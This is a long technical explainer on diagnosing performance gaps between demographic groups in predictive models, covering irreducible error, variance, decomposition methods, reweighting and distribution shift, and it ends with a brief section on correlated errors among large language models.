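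Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false positives. The false positive gap was already about 8 points, so more data of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

They also estimated that even an optimal classifier would misclassify 10–19% of the men and 4–7% of the women. Much of this difference is likely due to the lower base rate among women.

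Among executives and managers, the forest missed 41% of the high-earning women but 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% and 46%, respectively. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded features may explain pay less well for women in management than for men, and that more detailed job categories could help.

With the second dataset, the researchers predicted deaths in hospital from doctors' and nurses' notes on 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. White patients made up 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Error was much higher for Black patients than for Hispanic patients, although their death rates were similar (10.9% and 10.3%). Some gaps between ethnic groups shrank as the training data grew.

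For patients whose notes mainly concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% among Hispanic patients to 30% in the "Other" category. More training data seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommended adding features such as laboratory results. The 12% is uncertain, because only 832 patients in the whole dataset were Hispanic and few of them would have had cancer.

The third task was to predict star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them about books by women. The average squared error was 0.22 for books by men and 0.36 for books by women. The researchers then held the number of training reviews of books by men at 1,939 and gradually raised the number for books by women to match. The error for books by women fell far below the error for books by men. This is good evidence that a shortage of reviews of books by women caused the original gap.

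The estimate of irreducible error for the reviews is less convincing. Extrapolating to unlimited data gave an error of about 0.001 for both sexes, which would mean that a review's text determines its star rating almost perfectly. Two reviewers can write much the same thing and give different ratings, so the true figure is probably higher.

### Measuring variance directly

Chen and colleagues inferred the role of variance from the effect of adding data. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured it directly. They drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training data, trained a model on each and compared the models' predictions for the same test people. For each person, they calculated the share of pairs of models that agree, which they call self-consistency:

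self-consistency = 1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / [B(B − 1)]

where B is the number of models and B₀ and B₁ are the numbers that predict "no" and "yes". If 90 of 101 models predict "yes", self-consistency is about 0.80. It is 1 when they all agree and about 0.5 when they are evenly split.

In the COMPAS data, random forests had a self-consistency below 0.7 for about half the defendants. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so whether a model predicted they would reoffend depended mostly on its training sample. The pattern was almost identical across racial groups. In the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but self-consistency was lower for men than for women. Variance can therefore be large without causing a performance gap, and it can also differ between groups.

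Cooper and colleagues then took a majority vote of the models and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. Groups had nearly equal error rates after this step across most of their datasets and methods. They conclude that many published gaps may reflect the choice of one or a few unstable models. This is a serious problem for studies that test a single model, because their confidence intervals usually treat the model as fixed.

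However, withholding predictions also excludes the people who are hardest to predict from the score. In the Adult dataset, individual forests misclassified 17% of all test people on average, but about 40% of those whose predictions were withheld after the vote. A second version of the procedure averaged models before the vote, so it withheld fewer predictions. The gap between men and women in the share of high earners missed was 6.3 percentage points for individual models, 4.1 after the first procedure and 5.8 after the second. Most of the improvement from the first procedure may therefore have come from leaving people out.

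(The direction of this gap is the reverse of the one that Chen and colleagues found, apparently because Cooper and colleagues divided by everyone in each group. If 39% of high-earning men are missed and 30% of men are high earners, the missed men are about 12% of all men, which matches the 11.6% they report.)

Lower variance does not always narrow a gap either. In data on 244,107 New York mortgage applications, the second procedure reduced missed positive cases from 10.1% to 8.0% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 5.8% for others, so the gap grew from 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

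### Measuring the limit that the data set

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, separate discrimination that comes from the data (aleatoric) from discrimination that comes from how developers built the model (epistemic). They measure aleatoric discrimination by the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach while keeping the performance gap between groups below a chosen size. They measure epistemic discrimination by how far the model falls short of that limit. This differs from splitting a gap into irreducible error, bias and variance, because the limit includes the accuracy lost by keeping the gap small.

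They estimated the limit for Adult, COMPAS and two other datasets and compared it with five existing methods for reducing gaps, the best of which came close to it. They then erased feature values at random and filled each blank with the feature's most common value. The probability of erasing a value was 10%, 50% or 70% for one group (women in Adult, Black defendants in COMPAS) and 10% for everyone else. As more values disappeared in one group, the limit fell, and so did the accuracy of the method they tested. Collecting the missing values would have restored the erased information, which a better algorithm could not do.

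Wang and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on the same complete datasets to separate the limit from the effects of small samples. Their near-optimal results therefore show that the methods can use the available information well when trained on the whole population, but they don't show how much variance the methods would have with ordinary training data.

### How to estimate the parts

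A learning curve shows how a group's error changes with the amount of training data:

1. Set aside a test set with enough people from each group.
2. Train the method on random subsets of the remaining data, such as 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 people. Repeat this many times at each size; Chen and colleagues used 50 repetitions.
3. Calculate each group's average test error at each size.
4. Fit the curve α / n^β + δ to each group's errors.

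The term α / n^β is error that more data can remove, and it is mostly variance. The constant δ is the estimated error with unlimited data, which contains irreducible error and any bias that remains as the data grow. More cases should help if a group's curve is still falling steeply at the largest sample size, but probably won't if the curve is flat.

The slope of the learning curve near the available sample size is easier to estimate than δ. Chen and colleagues simulated data with a known irreducible error and trained models on between 32 and 131,072 cases, but extrapolating the curves still gave unreliable estimates of that error. Small groups have noisier curves. *Slice Tuner* (2020), which describes a system for deciding which data to collect, notes that a group's error can even rise with more data if the new cases are mislabelled or unrepresentative, or if training is unstable.

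Refitting the model on bootstrap samples, as Cooper and colleagues did, gives a more direct estimate of variance. Averaging the variance of each person's predictions over a group gives the group's variance, and subtracting this from the group's squared error leaves the sum of irreducible error and bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that many methods also have random elements, such as a neural network's starting values. Retraining on the same data with new starting values misses the variance due to the sample, so the analyst should vary both the sample and the starting values.

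Irreducible error is easiest to measure when there are two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, for the same features. Half of their squared difference equals the irreducible error on average. The product [y₁ − f(x)][y₂ − f(x)] equals the learning error on average, because the random parts of the two outcomes are unrelated. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of outcomes to train models of physical experiments, including wind-tunnel tests. It proves that with one outcome per input, its method can estimate only the sum of the two errors.

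Irreducible error is hard to estimate for events in people's lives because each person's outcome can be observed only once. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests asking several people to label the same case, which works for photographs or X-rays but not for events such as a missed appointment. When a dataset has only a few broad features, many people share the same values, and the variance of their outcomes estimates the irreducible error. With hundreds of features, almost everyone has a unique combination, so too few people match to calculate this variance.

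The nearest-neighbour method uses similar people instead of identical ones, predicting that each person will have the same outcome as the most similar person in the training data. Suppose the two people have the same true risk, r. The prediction is wrong if only one of them has the event, which has probability 2r(1 − r). An optimal classifier's probability of error is the smaller of r and 1 − r, so the nearest-neighbour error is never more than twice the optimal error. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (2026) credits this result to Thomas Cover and Peter Hart, who proved it in 1967 for unlimited data. With an observed error of 19%, the optimal error would be between about 10% and 19%. Chen and colleagues obtained their range for men in Adult this way, using the five nearest neighbours.

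The lower end of the range is valid only if neighbours have similar risks. In a small group, or with many features, even the closest person may have a quite different risk. The nearest-neighbour error is then too high, and half of it may exceed the optimal error. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares such methods on artificial data and gives minimum sample sizes that depend on the number of features.

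### Why bias can look like irreducible error

After an analyst removes the variance from a group's error, both bias and irreducible error remain. If the group's recorded outcomes are consistently scattered around a model's predictions, people with the same features may have different outcomes, or the model may be missing a complicated relationship between features and outcomes. Data with only one outcome for each combination of features could fit either explanation. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of irreducible error is guaranteed to converge at a known rate without assumptions about the data, such as that similar people have similar risks.

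Jiménez and colleagues demonstrated the problem with simulated data in which the outcome depended on one feature. In part of that feature's range, the outcome followed a rapidly changing curve with almost no noise. They trained several neural networks to estimate both the outcome and the amount of noise. The networks smoothed over the curve, their noise estimates included the resulting error, and their predictions were largely similar. Anyone relying on these estimates would have concluded that the outcomes in that range were unpredictable, when a better-fitting model could have predicted them almost exactly.

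Published "bias" figures can include irreducible error when they are calculated from recorded outcomes, because even an optimal prediction sometimes differs from the recorded outcome. For example, *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (2026) refits a classifier 50 times, tests it on a fixed half of the data and calculates bias by comparing the majority vote with the recorded outcomes.

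Comparing methods can partly separate bias from irreducible error. For squared error, a group's irreducible error is the same for every method, so it cancels when one method's error is subtracted from another's. Suppose a linear model has an error of 0.20 in a group, including a variance of 0.02, and a random forest has an error of 0.17, including a variance of 0.03. Subtracting the variances leaves 0.18 and 0.14. The linear model therefore has 0.04 more bias than the forest, and the group's irreducible error is at most 0.14. It could be much lower, because the forest may also have bias. Likewise, several methods with similar errors may all be missing the same pattern.

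### What irreducible error consists of

Irreducible error is irreducible only for a particular outcome and set of features. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty, notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. In the earlier example, the blood test divides people with a 50% risk into some with a 10% risk and others with a 90% risk, which would lower their irreducible error from 0.25 to 0.09.

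Lundberg and colleagues tried to identify such missing information in children's lives. They used the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers predicted outcomes for children born in large American cities around 2000. One task was to predict average school grades at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4, from 12,942 features recorded between birth and age 9. The best model had an R² of only 0.19 on held-out data.

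The researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer did not know the children's predicted or actual grades. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error.

The first was events that happened after the features were recorded. A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but later her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. Charles attended an online school and usually did well under his parents' supervision. In the term the survey covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, but the prediction was 3.15. His grades recovered when his mother made him come back upstairs. No survey at age 9 could have recorded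 either event. A different outcome, such as Charles's average over several years, might have been easier to predict.

Other facts existed by age 9, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school every morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Her average was 3.75, compared with a prediction of 3.04.

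The third source was coarse measurement. The survey asked children how close they felt to their mother, and Hennessey chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". In her interview, she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model could not distinguish her from children with much milder problems who gave the same answer. It predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25.

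These accounts explain how children with identical records can have different grades, but they cannot show how much of each child's error was irreducible. Nobody knows the true average grade for children with Bella's features, so part of her error may have been learning error. The families also knew how the children had done at school and may have looked for events to explain it. Children whom the model predicted well may have had similar upheavals. The study did not compare demographic groups, but if later upheavals are more common in one group, that group's predictions could have more irreducible error even if the survey measured everyone equally well.

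Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the missing facts differed from child to child. Recording many more facts would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error. Even with 1,000 features, a linear model that includes every pair of them has 500,500 coefficients to estimate, but the challenge's training data had only 2,121 children. The problem is worse for a small group if its outcomes depend on the features differently, because the model then has only that group's few cases to learn the difference from.

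## Separating who is in a group from how outcomes arise in it

A performance gap can arise because hard cases are more common in one group than in the other, which is a difference in composition. It can also arise because people with the same features tend to have different outcomes depending on their group, which is a difference in the relationship between features and outcomes. If a gap comes only from composition, better predictions for hard cases in both groups will narrow it. If it comes from the relationship, the model may need a separate fit for one group or a new feature that accounts for the difference.

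Suppose a model classifies patients in two new groups, A and B, and that patients with one illness are easy to classify while patients with several are hard.

| Cases | Share of A | Error in A | Share of B | Error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.10 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.30 | 70% | 0.40 |
| All | 100% | 0.14 | 100% | 0.31 |

The gap is 0.17. If A kept its own error rates but had B's mix of cases, its error would be 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24. By this calculation, composition accounts for 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10 of the gap and the relationship for the other 0.07. But the analyst could also start by keeping A's mix of cases and using B's error rates, which gives an error of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The relationship then accounts for 0.16 − 0.14 = 0.02 of the gap and composition for the other 0.15.

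The two answers differ by 0.05 because B has both more hard cases and a higher error rate in them. This difference is the extra share of hard cases (0.5) times the extra error rate (0.1), and the data don't show which cause it should be attributed to.

### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Demographers met this problem when they compared death rates in populations of different ages. Evelyn Kitagawa published two solutions in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out. One reports the shared amount separately, which here gives 0.10 for composition, 0.02 for the relationship and 0.05 for their interaction. The other uses averages of the two groups:

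composition part = Σ (share in B − share in A) × average error rate

relationship part = Σ (error in B − error in A) × average share

The sums run over the types of case. In the example, the composition part is −0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.125 and the relationship part is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Averaging is only a convention, but it makes the order of the steps irrelevant. If the two orders give very different answers, the analyst should report both.

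In 1973, the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published a regression-based version of Kitagawa's method, which Oaxaca used to study the pay gap between men and women. It fits a regression in each group and uses the coefficients in place of Kitagawa's rates, so it can handle numerical features such as years of schooling. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the two methods give the same results when the outcome is yes or no, every feature is categorical and the regression is fitted by ordinary least squares. To study a performance gap, the analyst uses each person's loss as the outcome instead of their pay.

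Economists call the composition part "explained" and the relationship part "unexplained". *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the method to ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that the unexplained part also includes the effect of anything the researchers did not observe. In the example, "several illnesses" is a broad category, so if B's patients in it have more illnesses than A's, part of the apparent difference in relationship is really a difference in composition.

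### Weighting one group to match another

With many features, the analyst can't sort people into a few types of case, but can still give A's cases weights that make their mix of features match B's. The weight for a person in A with features x is

w(x) = [P(B | x) / P(A | x)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

where P(B | x) is the share of people with features x who belong to B, and P(B) is B's share of everyone. DiNardo and colleagues proposed such weights in 1996, and *Decomposition of gender wage inequalities through calibration* uses them to make women's mix of characteristics resemble men's. For prediction errors, the method has four steps:

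1. Pool both groups' held-out cases and train a classifier to predict each person's group from the features.
2. Calculate the weight of each person in A from the classifier's probabilities.
3. Multiply each loss in A by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.
4. Subtract A's ordinary score from this weighted score to get the composition part, and subtract the weighted score from B's score to get the relationship part.

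In the example, easy cases in A get a weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and hard cases get 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted error is again 0.24. This estimate is less certain than an ordinary average because a few people have large weights. A common approximation for the equivalent number of unweighted people is (Σw)² / Σw², which is about 39 for 100 people from A.

The method becomes unreliable when the groups barely overlap. Suppose that only five of 1,000 people in A are hard cases. Each of the five has a weight of 140, so together they make up 70% of the weighted mix, and the weighted estimate is only about as precise as an unweighted one from ten people. If A has no hard cases at all, no weights can give it B's mix. A regression would still produce an answer by extending A's pattern to features that nobody in A has, but there would be no data from A to check that answer against.

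Adding features often reduces the overlap between groups, because the classifier can then separate the groups more easily. Leaving features out improves the overlap, but any group differences in the omitted features then count as differences in how the outcome depends on the remaining features.

### Comparing only people found in both groups

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid extreme weights by comparing the groups on a shared population, made up mostly of the kinds of people common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the shares of A and B with features x, the share in the new population is proportional to

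p(x)·q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

When the groups are the same size, this amounts to weighting each person in A by the probability that someone with their features belongs to B, and each person in B by the probability of belonging to A. People whose features clearly identify their group get weights near zero.

In the example, the shared population has 58% easy and 42% hard cases. The error on it is 0.183 with A's error rates and 0.225 with B's. The gap of 0.17 then has three parts:

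- 0.043 from A's own mix to the shared mix (composition)
- 0.042 from A's error rates to B's on the shared mix (relationship)
- 0.085 from the shared mix to B's own mix (composition)

The relationship part describes only the kinds of people found in both groups. If B's hardest patients have no counterparts in A, their errors count toward the composition part, although nobody knows how well the model would predict such patients in A. The method also needs a loss that averages over cases, so it does not work directly for F1.

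Cai and colleagues tested this decomposition on a model that predicts whether people have a job. They trained the model on census data from West Virginia and applied it in Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The relationship part of the drop was 6.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1, and the two composition parts were 0.8 and 1.4 points.

The researchers had created this difference by leaving out education. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Retraining the model on West Virginian data that included education raised its accuracy in Maryland to 70%. An apparent difference in how outcomes arise in two groups may therefore be a difference in who is in them, on a feature that nobody included. Finding that feature can take less work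 than collecting enough new cases to fit a separate model.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out which scores should be equal across groups. In some tasks, the features help cause the outcome, as when smoking contributes to heart disease. In others, the outcome causes the features, as when pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. The researchers assume that unobserved factors, such as living conditions, differ between groups and affect the features or the outcome, but they do not treat group membership itself as a cause.

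This gives four simple cases. The last column of the table shows what is equal for an optimal model that does not receive group membership as a feature.

| Case | Direction | What differs between groups | What is equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | features cause outcome | mix of features | calibration; average loss among people with the same features |
| Outcome shift | features cause outcome | risk for given features | nothing guaranteed |
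| Label shift | outcome causes features | base rate | sensitivity and false positive rate |
| Presentation shift | outcome causes features | features for a given outcome | nothing guaranteed |

Under covariate shift, the groups differ only in composition. In the other three cases, people with the same features have different risks depending on their group, so adding group membership should improve the predictions. In all four cases, an optimal model that includes group membership is calibrated in every group, but its overall accuracy or Brier score can still differ between groups.

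Under label shift, adding group membership to a model can improve calibration and make error rates unequal. Suppose that a disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. In both, a test is positive for 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy ones. A model that uses only the test result assigns a risk of 79% to everyone who tests positive. At a threshold of 60%, its sensitivity is 90% in both groups, but the true risks after a positive test are 90% in the first group and 50% in the second. A model that also uses group membership assigns the correct risks, but it flags nobody in the second group, so its sensitivity there is zero.

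### Testing whether features explain a gap

To find out which case applies, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population to match one group, then compare the model's score on the weighted population with its actual score on the group. If matching on the features removes the difference, the features explain the gap. Matching on the outcome instead should remove the difference under label shift if the model doesn't use group membership. Matching on predicted risk tests whether calibration is the same across groups.

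Each person's weight is the estimated probability of belonging to the group, so it cannot exceed 1. But if the features almost identify the group, the weighted population is mostly the group itself. The weighted population's score will then match the group's score no matter what causes the gap.

A poorly fitted model can also pass the test. If it ignores group membership and the groups differ only in their mix of features, it will make equally bad predictions for similar people in every group. The test would attribute the gap between groups to composition, but the gap need not be a difference in irreducible error, because a better model might remove much of it.

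Pfohl and colleagues applied the test to Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, which they divided by race and ethnicity. The first task was to predict which of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did ranged from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The second was to predict which of about 729,000 people on low incomes had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

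Adding race and ethnicity improved the income predictions only slightly, but it improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. The features also explained more of the differences between groups and the whole population for income than for insurance, where matching on the features generally did not remove the differences. The income gaps therefore look more like composition differences, while the insurance gaps include relationship differences. Nobody knows the true causal graph for either task, so these results can be evidence against a pure composition difference but can't show what produced the relationship difference.

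The smallest group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people, was an exception in the income task. The model was miscalibrated for this group. A separate model corrected this, but adding group membership to the shared model did not. Pfohl and colleagues suspect that the shared model had learned too little from the group's 8,910 records, which were less than 1% of the total.

### Groups that look well predicted but are not

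All these methods take the data as given. If some people are more likely to be in the dataset than others, a model can score well on a group in held-out data because the group's difficult cases are missing. Cai and colleagues trained another employment model only on people aged 25 or under, most of whom were still in school and easy to predict. Its accuracy in the general population was 66%, about 17 percentage points lower than among young people. Testing on held-out data from the same young sample would not have revealed this drop. The same could happen to a single group if, for example, a clinic's records included elderly patients only when they were well enough to travel.

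In that experiment, a new model trained on people of all ages reached 73%, so at least part of the loss was learning error. When the original sample contained too many young people but also some older ones, reweighting the training cases raised accuracy in the general population from 69% to 80% without new data.

The problem is more serious when a person's chance of being in the data depends on both outcome and group. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, 80% of people without the event entered the data in both groups, but only 50% of people with the event did in one group and 25% in the other. Suppose people with the same features have a true risk of 40% in both groups. In the data, 29% of these people in the first group and 17% in the second have the event. If the groups are equally large, a model that doesn't use group membership predicts a risk of 24% for all of them. This prediction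 appears too high for the second group, although it is far too low. A developer who lowered it to 17% to match the data would make it less accurate, but new held-out data from the same source would appear to support the change.

Recording outcomes less completely in one group can have a similar effect. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the people have a true risk of 0.2 and half have 0.6, but doctors record only half of the events in the second group. A model that receives group membership and fits the records perfectly predicts risks of 0.1 and 0.3 for the second group.

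| Brier score | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Against recorded outcomes | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Against true outcomes | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The model appears to predict the second group better, but it actually predicts that group worse. It is also perfectly calibrated against the records in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues point out that nobody can detect such errors from the observed data without knowing how the bias arises. One way to detect them is to test a random sample of people from each group for the outcome, whether or not a doctor had a reason to test them.

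### Finding who loses accuracy in a new setting, and why

The division into composition and relationship can also help explain why a model works less well after an organisation moves it to a new place. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2024) find this division too coarse on its own, because it leads only to broad fixes that involve every feature. It also does not identify which people are affected. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) address both problems with a method called SHIFT.

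The analyst first decides how large a subgroup must be, and how much accuracy it must lose, to be of concern. SHIFT searches for such a subgroup in one part of the data and tests it in another. It runs separate tests for losses due to a change in who is in the subgroup and losses due to a change in how outcomes relate to the features. If a test is significant, SHIFT checks whether a change in only one feature, or a few, could account for the losses. It reports every explanation of this kind that the data do not rule out. A small dataset can rule out very few explanations, so the analyst still has to investigate the features SHIFT reports.

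The tests can also miss real losses. In one simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, a relationship difference affected one subgroup, and SHIFT detected it in only 56% of datasets. Two existing tests detected it in 26% and 6%.

Singh and colleagues applied a hospital readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points overall but by 15.4 points in a subgroup with 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both kinds of difference. The researchers then found that these visits had been counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After they corrected this, the test for composition no longer found a significant loss in any subgroup, so the apparent difference between patients was at least partly due to data processing.

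The other application was a model of public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall and by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the Louisiana data. SHIFT identified demographic features as a possible explanation. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with using only those features to update predictions in the affected subgroup alone.

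| AUC in Louisiana | Everyone | Affected subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.692 | 0.590 |
| Retrained for everyone | 0.730 | 0.673 |
| Targeted update | 0.748 | 0.677 |

Both updates helped the affected subgroup about equally. The main argument for the targeted one is that general retraining made predictions worse for some other people. In one subgroup where predictions got worse, general retraining had an AUC of 0.418 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.59), compared with 0.664 (0.47 to 0.84) for the targeted update. However, these intervals are very wide, and the researchers chose this subgroup because general retraining had done badly there.

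### Whether a gap is unfair

Pfohl and colleagues argue that equal scores across groups are an unreliable test of fairness when the data accurately represent an unequal population. Scores can differ even when every predicted risk is correct, so a gap does not show that the developers did anything wrong. They prefer to ask whether each group's predictions are as accurate as the available information allows.

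Other researchers judge a model by the group it predicts worst and train it to improve that group's score. They see a gap as a reason to act whatever its cause, because people in that group are affected by more mistakes even if no developer could have avoided them. When that group's error is mostly irreducible, however, this approach may achieve little and draw effort away from another group whose predictions could improve.

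Critics can also object that a composition difference may itself be unjust. *Decomposing mental health inequities* interprets the "explained" part of a gap as unequal exposure to the social conditions that affect health. An optimal model isn't neutral either, because it is optimal only for the features that somebody chose to collect. Without education as a feature, the employment model could have been as good as its features allowed in West Virginia and still have worked badly for people in Maryland.

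Pfohl and colleagues accept that their argument depends on how people use the predictions. It assumes that accurate predictions for each group are consistent with fairness, which is easier to defend when people at higher risk benefit more from help and there is enough help for everyone. If a clinic has places only for patients with a risk above 70%, a group whose risks all lie near 50% will get none, even if half its members go on to have the event. Even if the clinic accepts that the model is not at fault, it could measure something that would separate those patients by risk, or keep some places for people the model can't rank.

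## What comparing several methods can and cannot show

Running several methods on the same data can show that one of them predicts a group worse than it needs to. If all of them predict a group badly, that is weaker evidence that the group is hard to predict, because the methods may share a weakness that another method, or better data, would remove.

The analyst trains every method on the same cases and features, tests it on the same held-out people and puts the errors in a table with a row for each group and a column for each method. The methods need similar amounts of tuning, or a poorly tuned one will look bad in every row. The table below gives average squared errors for three new groups. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

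| Group | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.197 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.167 | 0.130 | 0.140 | 0.146 |

All three methods have about twice as much error in B as in A. In C, the linear model does as badly as in B, but the other two do almost as well as in A.

### Group effects, method effects and interaction

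Each cell is the sum of four parts:

error = overall level + group effect + method effect + interaction

The overall level is the average of all nine cells, 0.146. A group effect is the row average minus the overall level, and a method effect is the column average minus the overall level. The interaction is what remains of a cell's error after subtracting these three parts. For the linear model in C, the overall level, group effect and method effect are 0.146, −0.002 and 0.021, which add up to 0.164 after rounding. The actual error is 0.20, so the interaction is 0.036.

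The other interactions are easy to misread. The linear model has an interaction of −0.018 in both A and B, as though it suited those groups, but it is no better there than the neural network. Its high error in C raises its column average, which makes its ordinary errors in A and B look low by comparison. Gaps between groups are simpler to interpret:

| Gap from A | Linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
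|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

B's disadvantage does not depend on the method, but most of C's disappears when the linear model is replaced. Irreducible error is the same for every method, so the linear model has at least 0.20 − 0.11 = 0.09 of learning error in C, and C's irreducible error is at most 0.11. For B, the same reasoning shows only that irreducible error is at most 0.19, and it could be far lower.

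The group effects also depend on which methods the analyst includes. If a second linear model with the same errors as the first replaced the neural network, C's average would rise from 0.143 to 0.17, even though the people in C were the same.

Whether a method appears to interact with group also depends on whether errors are compared by difference or by ratio. Suppose a method cuts every group's error by a fifth, lowering A's from 0.10 to 0.08 and B's from 0.20 to 0.16. The gap shrinks by 0.02, which is an interaction on the difference scale, but B's error is still twice A's, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. With squared error, differences are usually the better choice because subtraction removes the irreducible error.

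### Allowing for randomness in training

If the analyst trains each method only once, an apparent interaction may come from a lucky or unlucky run. Repeated runs can separate the two:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training people, and train every method on it with new random starting values.
2. Score all the models on the same held-out people and calculate each group's error.
3. Repeat this many times and average each cell. The spread across runs measures the randomness in training.
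4. Resample the held-out people, keeping all the predictions for each person together, to obtain a confidence interval for the interaction.

In the example, switching from the linear model to boosted trees lowers the error by 0.09 in C and by 0.01 in A, a difference of 0.08. If each group has 400 held-out people and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.018 and the interval runs from 0.045 to 0.115. That interval treats the models as fixed. If the difference also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, a single run could easily give 0.05 or 0.11. Averaging 20 runs would reduce the uncertainty from training to less than 0.005.

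Variation of this size is realistic. When Cooper and colleagues repeatedly trained logistic regressions on the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between non-white and white defendants averaged 2.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

### The argument from shared failure

An analyst who sees B's row may conclude that B is hard to predict. Written out, the argument is:

1. Every method in the comparison predicts B poorly.
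2. If the features contained enough information to predict B well, at least one of these methods would have used it.
3. Therefore, the features do not contain enough information.

The analyst can check the first premise with confidence intervals and repeated runs. The second is much harder to defend, because methods that look different can be limited by the same problems.

When a group such as B has few training cases, every method can predict poorly for it. Much of B's error may be variance, which more cases would reduce. The methods also learn from the same sample. If the few people in B with a serious illness all happened to recover, every method could learn that the illness is harmless in that group.

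Errors in recorded outcomes can make all the methods seem to have reached a limit even when the true outcomes are perfectly predictable. Suppose the features completely determine B's true outcomes, but a random quarter of the records are wrong. The event is then recorded for 75% of the people who had it and 25% of those who didn't. The best predictions of the records are therefore 0.75 and 0.25, with an average squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19.

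Methods trained to minimise absolute error when predicting a yes-or-no outcome do best by predicting 0 for anyone whose risk is below 50%. In a group where everyone has a risk of 40%, predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for predicting 0.4. Replacing a linear model with a neural network would not help if both used this loss. A more common problem is that training minimises the average loss over everyone, so a small group has little influence on any of the models.

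Methods that share an assumption can all make the same error. The neural networks that Jiménez and colleagues trained all treated the same rapidly changing curve as noise and smoothed it out. Similarly, if every method receives only a count of each patient's illnesses, none can learn that the order of the illnesses matters.

The methods also share the same features, so comparing them cannot show that B's outcomes are inherently unpredictable. One new measurement might predict them well. Sharing features doesn't weaken the conclusion above, which concerns only what these features contain.

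### How often different models make the same mistakes

Much of the recent research on shared errors concerns large language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

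Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of shared error has to subtract the agreement expected by chance. In its simplest form, for models that are either right or wrong, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they exceed this by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to use the probabilities that models give to each answer. Among 130 language models, similarity increased with accuracy, even though only models from different developers were compared.

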